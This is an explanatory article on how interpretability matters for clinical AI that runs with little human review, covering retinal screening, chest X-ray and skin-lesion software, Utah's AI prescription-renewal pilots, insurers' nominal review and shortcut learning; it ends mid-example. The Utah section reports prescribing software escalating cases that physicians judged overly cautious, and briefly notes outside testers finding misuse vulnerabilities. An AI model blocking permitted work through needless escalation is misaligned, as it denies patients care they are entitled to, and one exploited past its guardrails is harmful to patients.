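# Interpretability of clinical AI that runs with little human supervision

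## What supervision and interpretability mean for clinical AI

Clinical AI is software with a learned model whose output affects a patient's diagnosis, triage or treatment. Engineers build a learned model by fitting it to past cases, such as retinal photographs that experts have already graded, rather than writing its rules by hand. Much of this software advises a clinician, who then makes the decision. Some of it now runs with no clinician looking at the case before somebody acts on the result.

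Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Its usefulness depends a lot on supervision. A doctor who reviews each case can check an explanation against the scan. If nobody reviews the case, an explanation can still help engineers and regulators before the system goes into use, or investigators after a mistake, but nobody is there to use it to catch the mistake as it happens.

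### One photograph, two systems

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Doctors treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Putting retinal cameras in family doctors' offices is one way to reach the rest.

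In an assistive system, a nurse photographs the patient's retinas, and the software marks suspicious spots or gives a probability of disease. A clinician who can read retinal images then looks at the photographs and the software's output and makes the decision. If the software has missed a haemorrhage, the clinician may still see it.

A system is autonomous when people act on its output before, or without, a clinician's review of the case. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, works this way. In the trial that Abràmoff and colleagues ran at ten primary care sites, the operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the four pictures are sharp and well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If they fail this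 check, the operator can try up to three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try up to three more times. Once the pictures pass, a second algorithm produces a positive or negative result. UPI (2018) reported that the positive result includes an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, and that the negative result ends with "rescreen in 12 months".

A person can step in before the output, before the action, or only in a later audit. Both systems let the operator retake a blurred picture before the output. The software can also abstain, which means it refuses to decide and passes the case to a person. In the trial, 33 of 852 participants (4%) got no result after all attempts, and ten of those 33 had the disease, so abstaining is safe only if the patient then sees someone.

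A human reader checks the assistive system's output before anyone acts on it, but whether anyone checks the autonomous system's output first depends on the result. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who examines the eyes before treating anything. Abràmoff and colleagues rely on this when they argue that false alarms will not lead to unnecessary treatment. A patient with a negative result goes home, and nobody who can read a retina has looked at the patient's eyes. The family doctor can still refer the patient but has little to go on. The system also checks for only one condition. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result, though a human reader might have noticed the enlargement.

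The remaining check is an audit, in which someone rereads a sample of stored photographs or goes back to one after a patient has lost vision. An audit can improve the system for later patients, but it may come too late to help the patient whose photograph is reread.

### Degrees of autonomy

The word "autonomous" can mean several things. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on responsibility for medical AI, separates autonomy in producing an output, such as a diagnosis, from autonomy in deciding whether to act on it. IDx-DR is fully autonomous in the first sense but only partly in the second, because a doctor's office still carries out the referral. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* uses "autonomous" in a similarly limited sense: no physician reviews the image at the point of care, but the system screens people for referral and does not give a final diagnosis.

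Tools for the same task can be at opposite ends of the supervision scale. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* compares two chest X-ray tools. One shows a radiologist the probability of an abnormality, while the other identifies normal X-rays and writes their reports itself, so no radiologist sees them. Partially automated systems are in between. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes them as making the medical decision but asking for human input in certain instances.

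The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a finer scale in an appendix to CPT, the code set with which American doctors report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the responsible panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies data without a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a score or a category that contributes to the patient's management. Autonomous software interprets the case by itself, at one of three levels:

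- Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must implement or reject it.
- Level II will go ahead unless a physician cancels the action, for which the software has to allow a reasonable opportunity, for instance by sending an alert.
- Level III starts the action itself and continues until a physician chooses to intervene.

This scale does not closely match the level of supervision. If a physician properly reviews every recommendation from a Level I product, it is an assistive system for the purposes of patient safety. At Level II, a physician who does not respond is treated as consenting, whether they agreed or were busy. Doctors also seem to have found the boundaries unclear. The AMA's account of the revision, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, reports that physicians wanted more guidance on when they had to interpret an output and when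 it could stand alone.

Review can also be nominal, as when a clinician signs off every result but almost never changes one. A system reviewed this way is close to autonomous in practice, even though its documentation describes it as assistive.

### How often the result is wrong

Four measures describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no test. Suppose 1,000 people are tested for a disease that 5% of them have, and the test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy.

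| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Negative result | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

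The negative predictive value is high even though the test missed one sick person in ten, because most people in the group were healthy to begin with. Clearing all 1,000 of them without testing anyone would give a negative predictive value of 95%. For a system that sends people home unseen, sensitivity is therefore the number to ask for, since a high negative predictive value on its own is weak evidence of safety.

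Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the group tested. In the IDx-DR trial, the system detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of 621 without it, so sensitivity was 87% and specificity 90%, much as in the example. But about 24% of these participants had the disease, partly because recruitment targeted people with high blood sugar. The positive predictive value was therefore 73% and the negative predictive value 96%.

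An unsupervised system can miss patients and still do better than the care they would otherwise get. Most of the 25 patients this system missed had milder disease, since it flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose study the system's maker funded, cite earlier work in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

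### Why a trained network is opaque

Error counts show how often a model fails, but not why it failed in a particular case. For many models, the developers can't explain that either.

A neural network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, until the last layer produces a number that the software compares with a threshold. Training software compares the network's output with an expert's label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the layers and the examples but not the individual weights, and a single weight does not usually stand for anything a doctor would recognise. The makers could print out every weight and still be unable to explain in medical terms why one photograph crossed the threshold. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue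 similarly in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that even the most complex algorithm can be described completely, but the description may be too unwieldy for a human to understand.

A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. One cause is the model's complexity. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020), following a typology by Burrell, describes two others. A company may withhold details that would make the model understandable, or the observer may lack the expertise to understand it. For example, a formula that is clear to a statistician may mean nothing to a nurse.

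A system can also be only partly opaque. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the typical lesions of retinopathy: microaneurysms (small bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Another model combines their outputs into a result. An engineer with access could presumably check which detector had responded to a photograph. It would be harder to find out how the haemorrhage detector distinguishes blood from a speck on the lens, because that detector is itself a neural network. Outsiders can't check any of this because the source code is not available.

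Some defenders of opaque models reply that doctors also have "black box brains". The reply has some merit, and Ordish and Hall concede that the reasons people give for their actions are often rationalisations after the fact. They also cite Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, who answers that human brains work alike, so people can question, teach and correct one another, but a clinician cannot do that with a network's weights.

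Opacity and autonomy are separate properties, though writers often confuse them. An opaque model can advise a careful doctor, and a short checklist that anyone can read can run unsupervised. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They complain that many of the arguments equate unexplainable AI with automated decision-making. They find the case against opaque models compelling when the system is autonomous, but much weaker otherwise.

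### Interpretability, transparency and post hoc explanation

A model is globally interpretable if people can follow the logic that leads to all of its possible outputs, and locally interpretable if they can know the reasons for a single output, such as a patient's referral.

Transparency means disclosing information about a system, such as its training data, tests and limits. The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. By that definition, a maker can be quite transparent about a model that nobody understands. Not everyone uses the term this way, however. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points to an influential paper by Lipton that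 uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes after the model has been trained. The usual example is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the result. Developers like this approach because they can choose whichever model performs best and add the explanation later. However, the explanation is often an approximation of the model and may be wrong. Even a correct one may explain little. Ordish and Hall observe that a map of where the model found its evidence does not show how the model used it.

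An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, uses both terms in nearly this sense and shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If developers train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model, the generator will produce convincing reasons, but they may have nothing to do with the model's decision.

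An eye doctor will find a heat map plausible if it highlights a haemorrhage. But if the model responded to the overall brightness of the image, the map is unfaithful and gives the doctor a reason to trust a result that deserves suspicion. A faithful map that highlighted the empty border of the image would look absurd but be far more useful. This is why the 2020 paper calls a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case where legal consequences follow. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applies this concern to clinical decision support, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking may choose the wrong treatment. It adds that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, whereas plausibility is easy to test by asking people.

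### Who needs an explanation

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions it makes possible, and these differ by audience.

Developers want to know what causes errors across thousands of cases so they can repair the model or its training data. For example, Abràmoff and colleagues found that their system raised fewer false alarms in people over 65, probably because a membrane in younger eyes reflects more light and can be mistaken for exudates. A developer could then add more photographs of younger people's retinas to the training data.

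A clinician must decide whether to accept or override one output for one patient. To do that, they need an explanation that refers to medical features. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and can't learn that from a list of active pixels.

The patient may first want to know whether a human was involved, then why the result came out as it did and whether to seek a second opinion. For autonomous systems, *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* proposes that physicians clearly disclose the autonomous decision functions and obtain the patient's specific authorisation. This is mostly a matter of transparency, and a clinic can do it no matter how opaque the model is.

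Regulators mainly need summaries of how a system behaves across groups of patients to decide whether to allow it on the market and on what terms. An incident investigator starts from a single harmed patient and works backwards, so they need the original photograph, the version of the software that processed it, and an explanation that is faithful to how the software reached its output. An explanation that is merely plausible could lead them to the wrong cause.

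## Where clinical AI runs with little or no human review

Writers on AI safety often name healthcare as a sector where AI will make serious decisions with few people checking them. A wrong decision can blind or kill a patient. Clinics are short of staff and see huge numbers of similar cases, and some of their tasks are narrow enough for software to take over completely, such as reading one kind of photograph or renewing an existing prescription.

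People who want more automation base their case on much the same facts. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Prescription renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues estimate in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) that about 40 million Americans with diabetes need an eye exam every year.

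The same paper calls expert readers the most expensive part of services that photograph retinas in a clinic and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. A clinic that buys an autonomous system therefore saves money mainly by removing the reader. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that the costs of such systems are mostly fixed, so each further case costs very little. If the clinic pays a doctor to check every output, it loses much of that saving.

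On the other hand, healthcare has strict rules about who may decide what. Normally only licensed clinicians can prescribe a drug, and companies need a regulator's permission to sell diagnostic software. About 40 American states have passed laws on how far providers can use AI in clinical care, by Holland & Knight's count. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly remove the reviewer. They also leave records of what regulators have allowed, so the claim can be compared with actual deployments.

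### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries from September 1995 to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

The total overstates the number of products, because each separately authorised version gets its own entry. Alshahrani estimates that there are 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, and in some of these the AI may only reduce noise in the image.

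There appears to be no published count of how many of these devices are autonomous. The FDA's list doesn't record whether a clinician checks a device's output before anyone acts on it. The share is probably very small. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76%), and a typical radiology product marks or sorts images that a radiologist still reads. Retinal screening is the best-established autonomous use in the United States, but the ophthalmic panel has only ten entries (0.6%), including any software for other eye conditions.

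Even an exact count from the FDA's list would miss a lot of unsupervised use. The FDA says the list is incomplete, and many hospital risk models, insurers' algorithms and general-purpose chatbots reach patients without device authorisation. Authorisation also shows only that a company may sell a device, not that clinics have bought it.

### Retinal screening

Three retinal systems can give a result in the United States without an expert reading the photographs: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt (cleared by the FDA in 2020), and the newer AEYE-DS. With all three, clinic staff take the photographs and act on a yes-or-no result.

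*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt. EyeArt missed a smaller share of sick people than IDx-DR, which caught 87%, but the two trials tested different patients, so the figures do not show which system is better.

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye and works with a desktop or handheld camera. In its main trial, staff who had never photographed a retina took the pictures, and three graders at an independent centre judged a separate set of professional images. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 91%. Together with the predictive values Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report, these figures imply that the system detected 53 of the 57 people with the disease. With so few sick participants, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%.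 About four in ten of the people the system flagged did not have the disease.

The paper describes three trials, but the second used the handheld camera on 317 people from the first, so it is better evidence about the camera than about new patients. The third recruited separately and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%. Several authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

Ordinary clinics often get worse results than the makers' trials. Jukić and colleagues cite real-world sensitivities for AI retinal screening between 51% and 86%, and specificities between 60% and 84%. At a sensitivity of 51%, the software misses almost half of the people who have the disease. They also cite a comparison of seven autonomous systems in which only one matched human graders on both measures. A Thai national programme did much better, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% over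 7,651 examinations, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The range is too wide for a clinic to assume it will match the maker's trial.

Poor photographs are part of the problem. The same review reports that photographs taken without pupil-widening drops are unreadable in 12% to 43% of cases. Operators of AEYE-DS got readable photographs from more than 99% of participants, but they were allowed six attempts, the last three with drops, as in the IDx-DR trial. A busy clinic may make fewer attempts.

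Few patients have had one of these exams. Jukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say IDx-DR and EyeArt together account for less than 0.1% of all American screenings. The two figures are compatible because both are upper limits, and one counts patients while the other counts screenings. The lower figure comes from a competitor with a reason to describe the older systems as failures. IDx-DR's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system, but clinics that have it may rarely use it.

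American doctors have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021, so payment alone doesn't explain the low numbers. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues blame the equipment. They say imaging for IDx-DR can take up to 30 minutes and about a quarter of patients need eye drops. Legal risk might also deter clinics, though IDx-DR's maker accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional among AI vendors.

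Patients who get AI screening are more likely to see an ophthalmologist and to have confirmed disease. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that the software finds disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. It could also mean that clinics offer the screening to patients already at higher risk.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, reports whether a suspicious skin lesion looks like skin cancer or something harmless. It analyzes a photograph that staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. When a hospital in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses DERM autonomously, a patient with a harmless result can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph.

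In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technology, recommended DERM on condition that hospitals collect further evidence while using it. NICE also wanted a clinician to give a second read for patients with black or brown skin, because there was less evidence on how well the software works for them. DERM can therefore work autonomously for some patients while only assisting a clinician with others.

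Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. If the hospitals had used it autonomously, radiologists would still have read 92% of all the X-rays. The software was very safe in this study largely because it referred so many X-rays to radiologists, which also limited how much work it could save.

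Tuberculosis screening has gone further in removing human review, at least in principle. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes could use software instead of a human reader when screening people aged 15 or over with chest X-rays. The software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a threshold set by the programme get a laboratory test of their sputum. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have X-ray machines but few radiologists, so without the software the X-rays might not be read at all. Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five products on nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh, and all five did better than the local radiologists.

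As with retinal screening, only positive results get a further check. A person whose tuberculosis is missed can also infect others.

### Utah's prescription pilots

The systems described so far screen or sort patients, and a person decides on any treatment. Utah is testing software that could prescribe treatment itself. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules for a company, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use the sandbox to renew prescriptions.

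In Doctronic's pilot program, a patient confirms their identity and that they are in Utah, then names the drug. The software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and any change in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It must not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a physician. The program covers about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

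The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the later phases. In phase two, the software issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check a random sample.

Published accounts disagree on how much physicians review. Healthesystems, summarising the contract, reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% of cases each month. Becker's Hospital Review reports that they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would take much longer. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. This last difference determines whether a physician ever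 sees most of the renewals from that phase.

The later phases have not yet begun. In July 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October a physician still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state had introduced Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills, but this evidence suggests it was still an assistive system.

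#### What the first five months found

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians reviewing the recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the remaining 9%, they asked for more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians supported renewal 97% of the time.

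Out of 100 requests, the software would recommend about 72 renewals, and the first physician would hesitate over six or seven of them. The second physician would support all but about two of those. In a later phase, all the recommended renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician had seen them. Some of the hesitation was probably excessive, since the second physician usually disagreed with the first. But it is generous to count a renewal as appropriate when only one of two physicians supports it.

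The 91% also warrants caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not notice the omission. The figure is also lower than the 99.2% Doctronic gave the state before the launch, when it claimed that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in that share of 500 urgent care cases. That was a different task, and the company had reviewed the cases itself.

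Physicians thought 69% of the software's escalations were right and 31% were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, however, quotes Utah's AI office calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Fewer escalations would make the service more convenient, but would also reduce the number of cases that a physician is certain to see in later phases.

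About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how safe the software would be without their review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

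#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which somebody has to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

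The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to look at the data.

This answered only part of the objection. Physician review made the pilot reasonably safe in April, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can reduce that review. The board's argument about reassessment applies mainly to the later phases, when the state would have to rely on the software's questions and on checks after the event. The state's best reply is that it will not start those phases until the earlier ones have shown consistent safety. Whether the earlier phases can show this depends on how good the physicians' review is.

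The two sides also disagree about what to compare the software with. The board compares it with a physician who knows the patient and reconsiders the prescription at each refill. The state compares it with how people actually get refills. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it argued that existing rules already allow some renewals based on dispensing records alone, and that telehealth companies have refilled prescriptions for years without the patient's earlier medical records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would therefore hold it to a higher standard than its competitors.

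This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the existing standard is safe enough. Even a hurried telehealth doctor can notice something odd that no checklist covers. An automated system can repeat the same omission for every patient until somebody finds it. The state seems to have moved towards the board's position since then, because KPCW reports that a newer refill pilot includes better integration with electronic health records as one of the lessons learned.

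The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Other critics have focused on responsibility. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, wrote that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. The Associated Press noted that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

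#### The FDA's position

In January 2026 the FDA declined to take a position on the dispute, calling the matter outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

But Utah cannot waive federal law. Holland & Knight point out that the state has only promised not to enforce some of its own rules, and that the FDA keeps its authority over medical devices. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, has said that Utah will handle the state's side and leave the federal side to the FDA. For now, a state office has reviewed software that may eventually renew prescriptions unsupervised, but the software has not gone through the federal review that IDx-DR had to pass before it could screen for one eye disease.

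#### The later pilots

Utah has since approved further pilots, three of them in October 2026. Each begins with clinicians checking the software's work in advance.

| Company | What the software may do | How review is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew non-controlled psychiatric drugs for stable patients | First 250 requests in advance, next 1,000 afterwards, then random monthly samples |
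| Nolla Health | Issue first-time and repeat prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients in advance, next 400 in a weekly review afterwards, then at least 10% monthly |
| August AI | Renew about 148 drugs for long-term conditions | In advance at first, afterwards in later phases |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems | Physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase |

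Legion's patients may be at particular risk if the software misses a warning sign. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy must trigger immediate review by a clinician. The software depends on patients to report most of these signs accurately when they answer a few questions.

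Nolla's pilot gives software a larger role than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. The app scores the patient's acne from facial photographs, combines the score with their medical history and picks a treatment. The drugs are fairly safe, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. In the later phases, that clinician may never have seen the patient's case.

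The state has also changed how it sets up pilots. Nolla met with the medical board before getting permission, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms, ranks its drugs by risk, and has outside evaluators assess the product, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Companies must also meet a condition before each reduction in review, such as a set rate of agreement with physicians.

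### Thin review in hospitals and insurance

Many hospitals use predictive models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, readmission or sudden decline. A nurse or doctor usually receives the score and decides what to do. But clinicians can judge a score properly only if they know roughly how often it is right for patients like theirs, and a model can perform differently in a new hospital.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of them used predictive models, most often from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and their answers do not show how carefully they tested their models or how often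 clinicians overrode them. Even if a clinician reviews each case, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can weaken that check.

Health insurers have been accused of more extreme cases of nominal review. Their algorithms can affect care without diagnosing anyone, because patients often can't afford treatment that the insurer won't pay for. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice, and that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of the claims but let those for breach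 of contract go ahead.

The 90% figure is an allegation and applies only to people who appealed. Few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so the figure does not show that 90% of all the estimates were wrong.

The case against Cigna is more directly about human review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of its PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx compares the patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and doctors could then refuse the mismatched claims in batches. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. Patients have sued in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed.

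If Cigna's description is correct, PxDx has no learned model and is not clinical AI in the sense used here. It is still relevant because requiring a doctor to make the final decision achieves little if the doctor can sign hundreds of decisions without opening a file. PxDx also seems easy to understand, since it works from a list, but its interpretability made no difference to patients if nobody checked whether the list suited their case.

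### Chatbots that patients consult by themselves

General-purpose chatbots may be the largest unsupervised use of AI in health. People describe a symptom, get advice and decide whether to see a doctor, without a clinician reading the exchange. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health every day. A 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF found that about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

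Neither figure measures how many people act on the advice. Some users will be asking what a word on a lab report means, while others may be deciding whether chest pain can wait until morning. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that people rely on its product. If one in a hundred of those users made a decision about care based on the answer, that would still be 400,000 people a day.

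Chatbots also have the least defined task of these systems. IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of photograph, and its makers could measure how often it was wrong. A chatbot answers any question, however it is worded, and can't examine anyone. If it wrongly reassures someone who then stays at home, there is usually no referral or medical record that could later reveal the mistake.

### How far the claim holds

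The claim is mostly wrong as a description of formal medical care in 2026. Regulators have allowed a few autonomous systems for narrow tasks, and in the United States the oldest had reached only a small minority of eligible patients after several years. In the most widely discussed prescribing system, a physician still approved every renewal. Staff shortages have created demand for autonomous AI, but equipment problems, licensing rules and cautious regulators have so far slowed its adoption.

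The claim is more convincing as a prediction. Utah's agreements set out how review will shrink if the software performs well, and other states are considering similar programmes. In July 2026 the American government also proposed a new Medicare payment category for software-based services, with retinal AI among the first 21 codes, according to Holland & Knight. If clinics could earn more from these systems, they would have a stronger reason to buy them.

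Chatbots already run largely without human review, and the same may be true of AI at some hospitals and insurers where a person is officially in charge. Device lists and pilot agreements give little information about these uses. A regulator can learn from IDx-DR's authorisation that nobody reads the photographs before a negative result goes out. To find out whether a doctor at an insurer reads the files, the regulator would need to know how long the doctor spends on each one and how often the doctor disagrees with the software.

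## How an accurate model can rely on the wrong evidence

A model can give the right answer for most patients without detecting their disease. It may have learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray, or a treatment that doctors had already started. Sensitivity and specificity don't reveal this, because they are calculated only from the number of right and wrong answers. An autonomous system also has no reviewer who might notice the problem.

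A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "Clever Hans behavior" among several terms for relying on shortcuts. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Written records can cause a related problem if they reveal the decision the model is supposed to predict. Good average performance can also hide frequent failures in one group of patients.

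The evidence for these failures comes from laboratory tests and stored patient data, not from reports of injured patients.

### How training produces a shortcut

In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung, and the lung partly or fully collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) explain in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that popular X-ray datasets often contain images taken after treatment, so the tube and the diagnosis tend to appear together.

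Suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays. Pneumothorax is present in 100 of them, and 80 of those also show a drain. Of the other 900, only 10 show a drain.

1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on these X-rays. Nothing in the procedure separates a sign of disease from a piece of plastic.
2. The rule "a drain means pneumothorax" finds 80 of the 100 sick patients and clears 890 of the 900 others. The edge of a collapsed lung can be faint and the tube is easy to detect, so responding to the tube is a quick way to reduce the error.
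3. The developer tests the model on X-rays held back from training. These come from the same hospital and show drains just as often, so the rule again has a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 99%.
4. A hospital installs the model in its emergency department, where patients with a new pneumothorax don't have a drain yet. The rule finds none of them.

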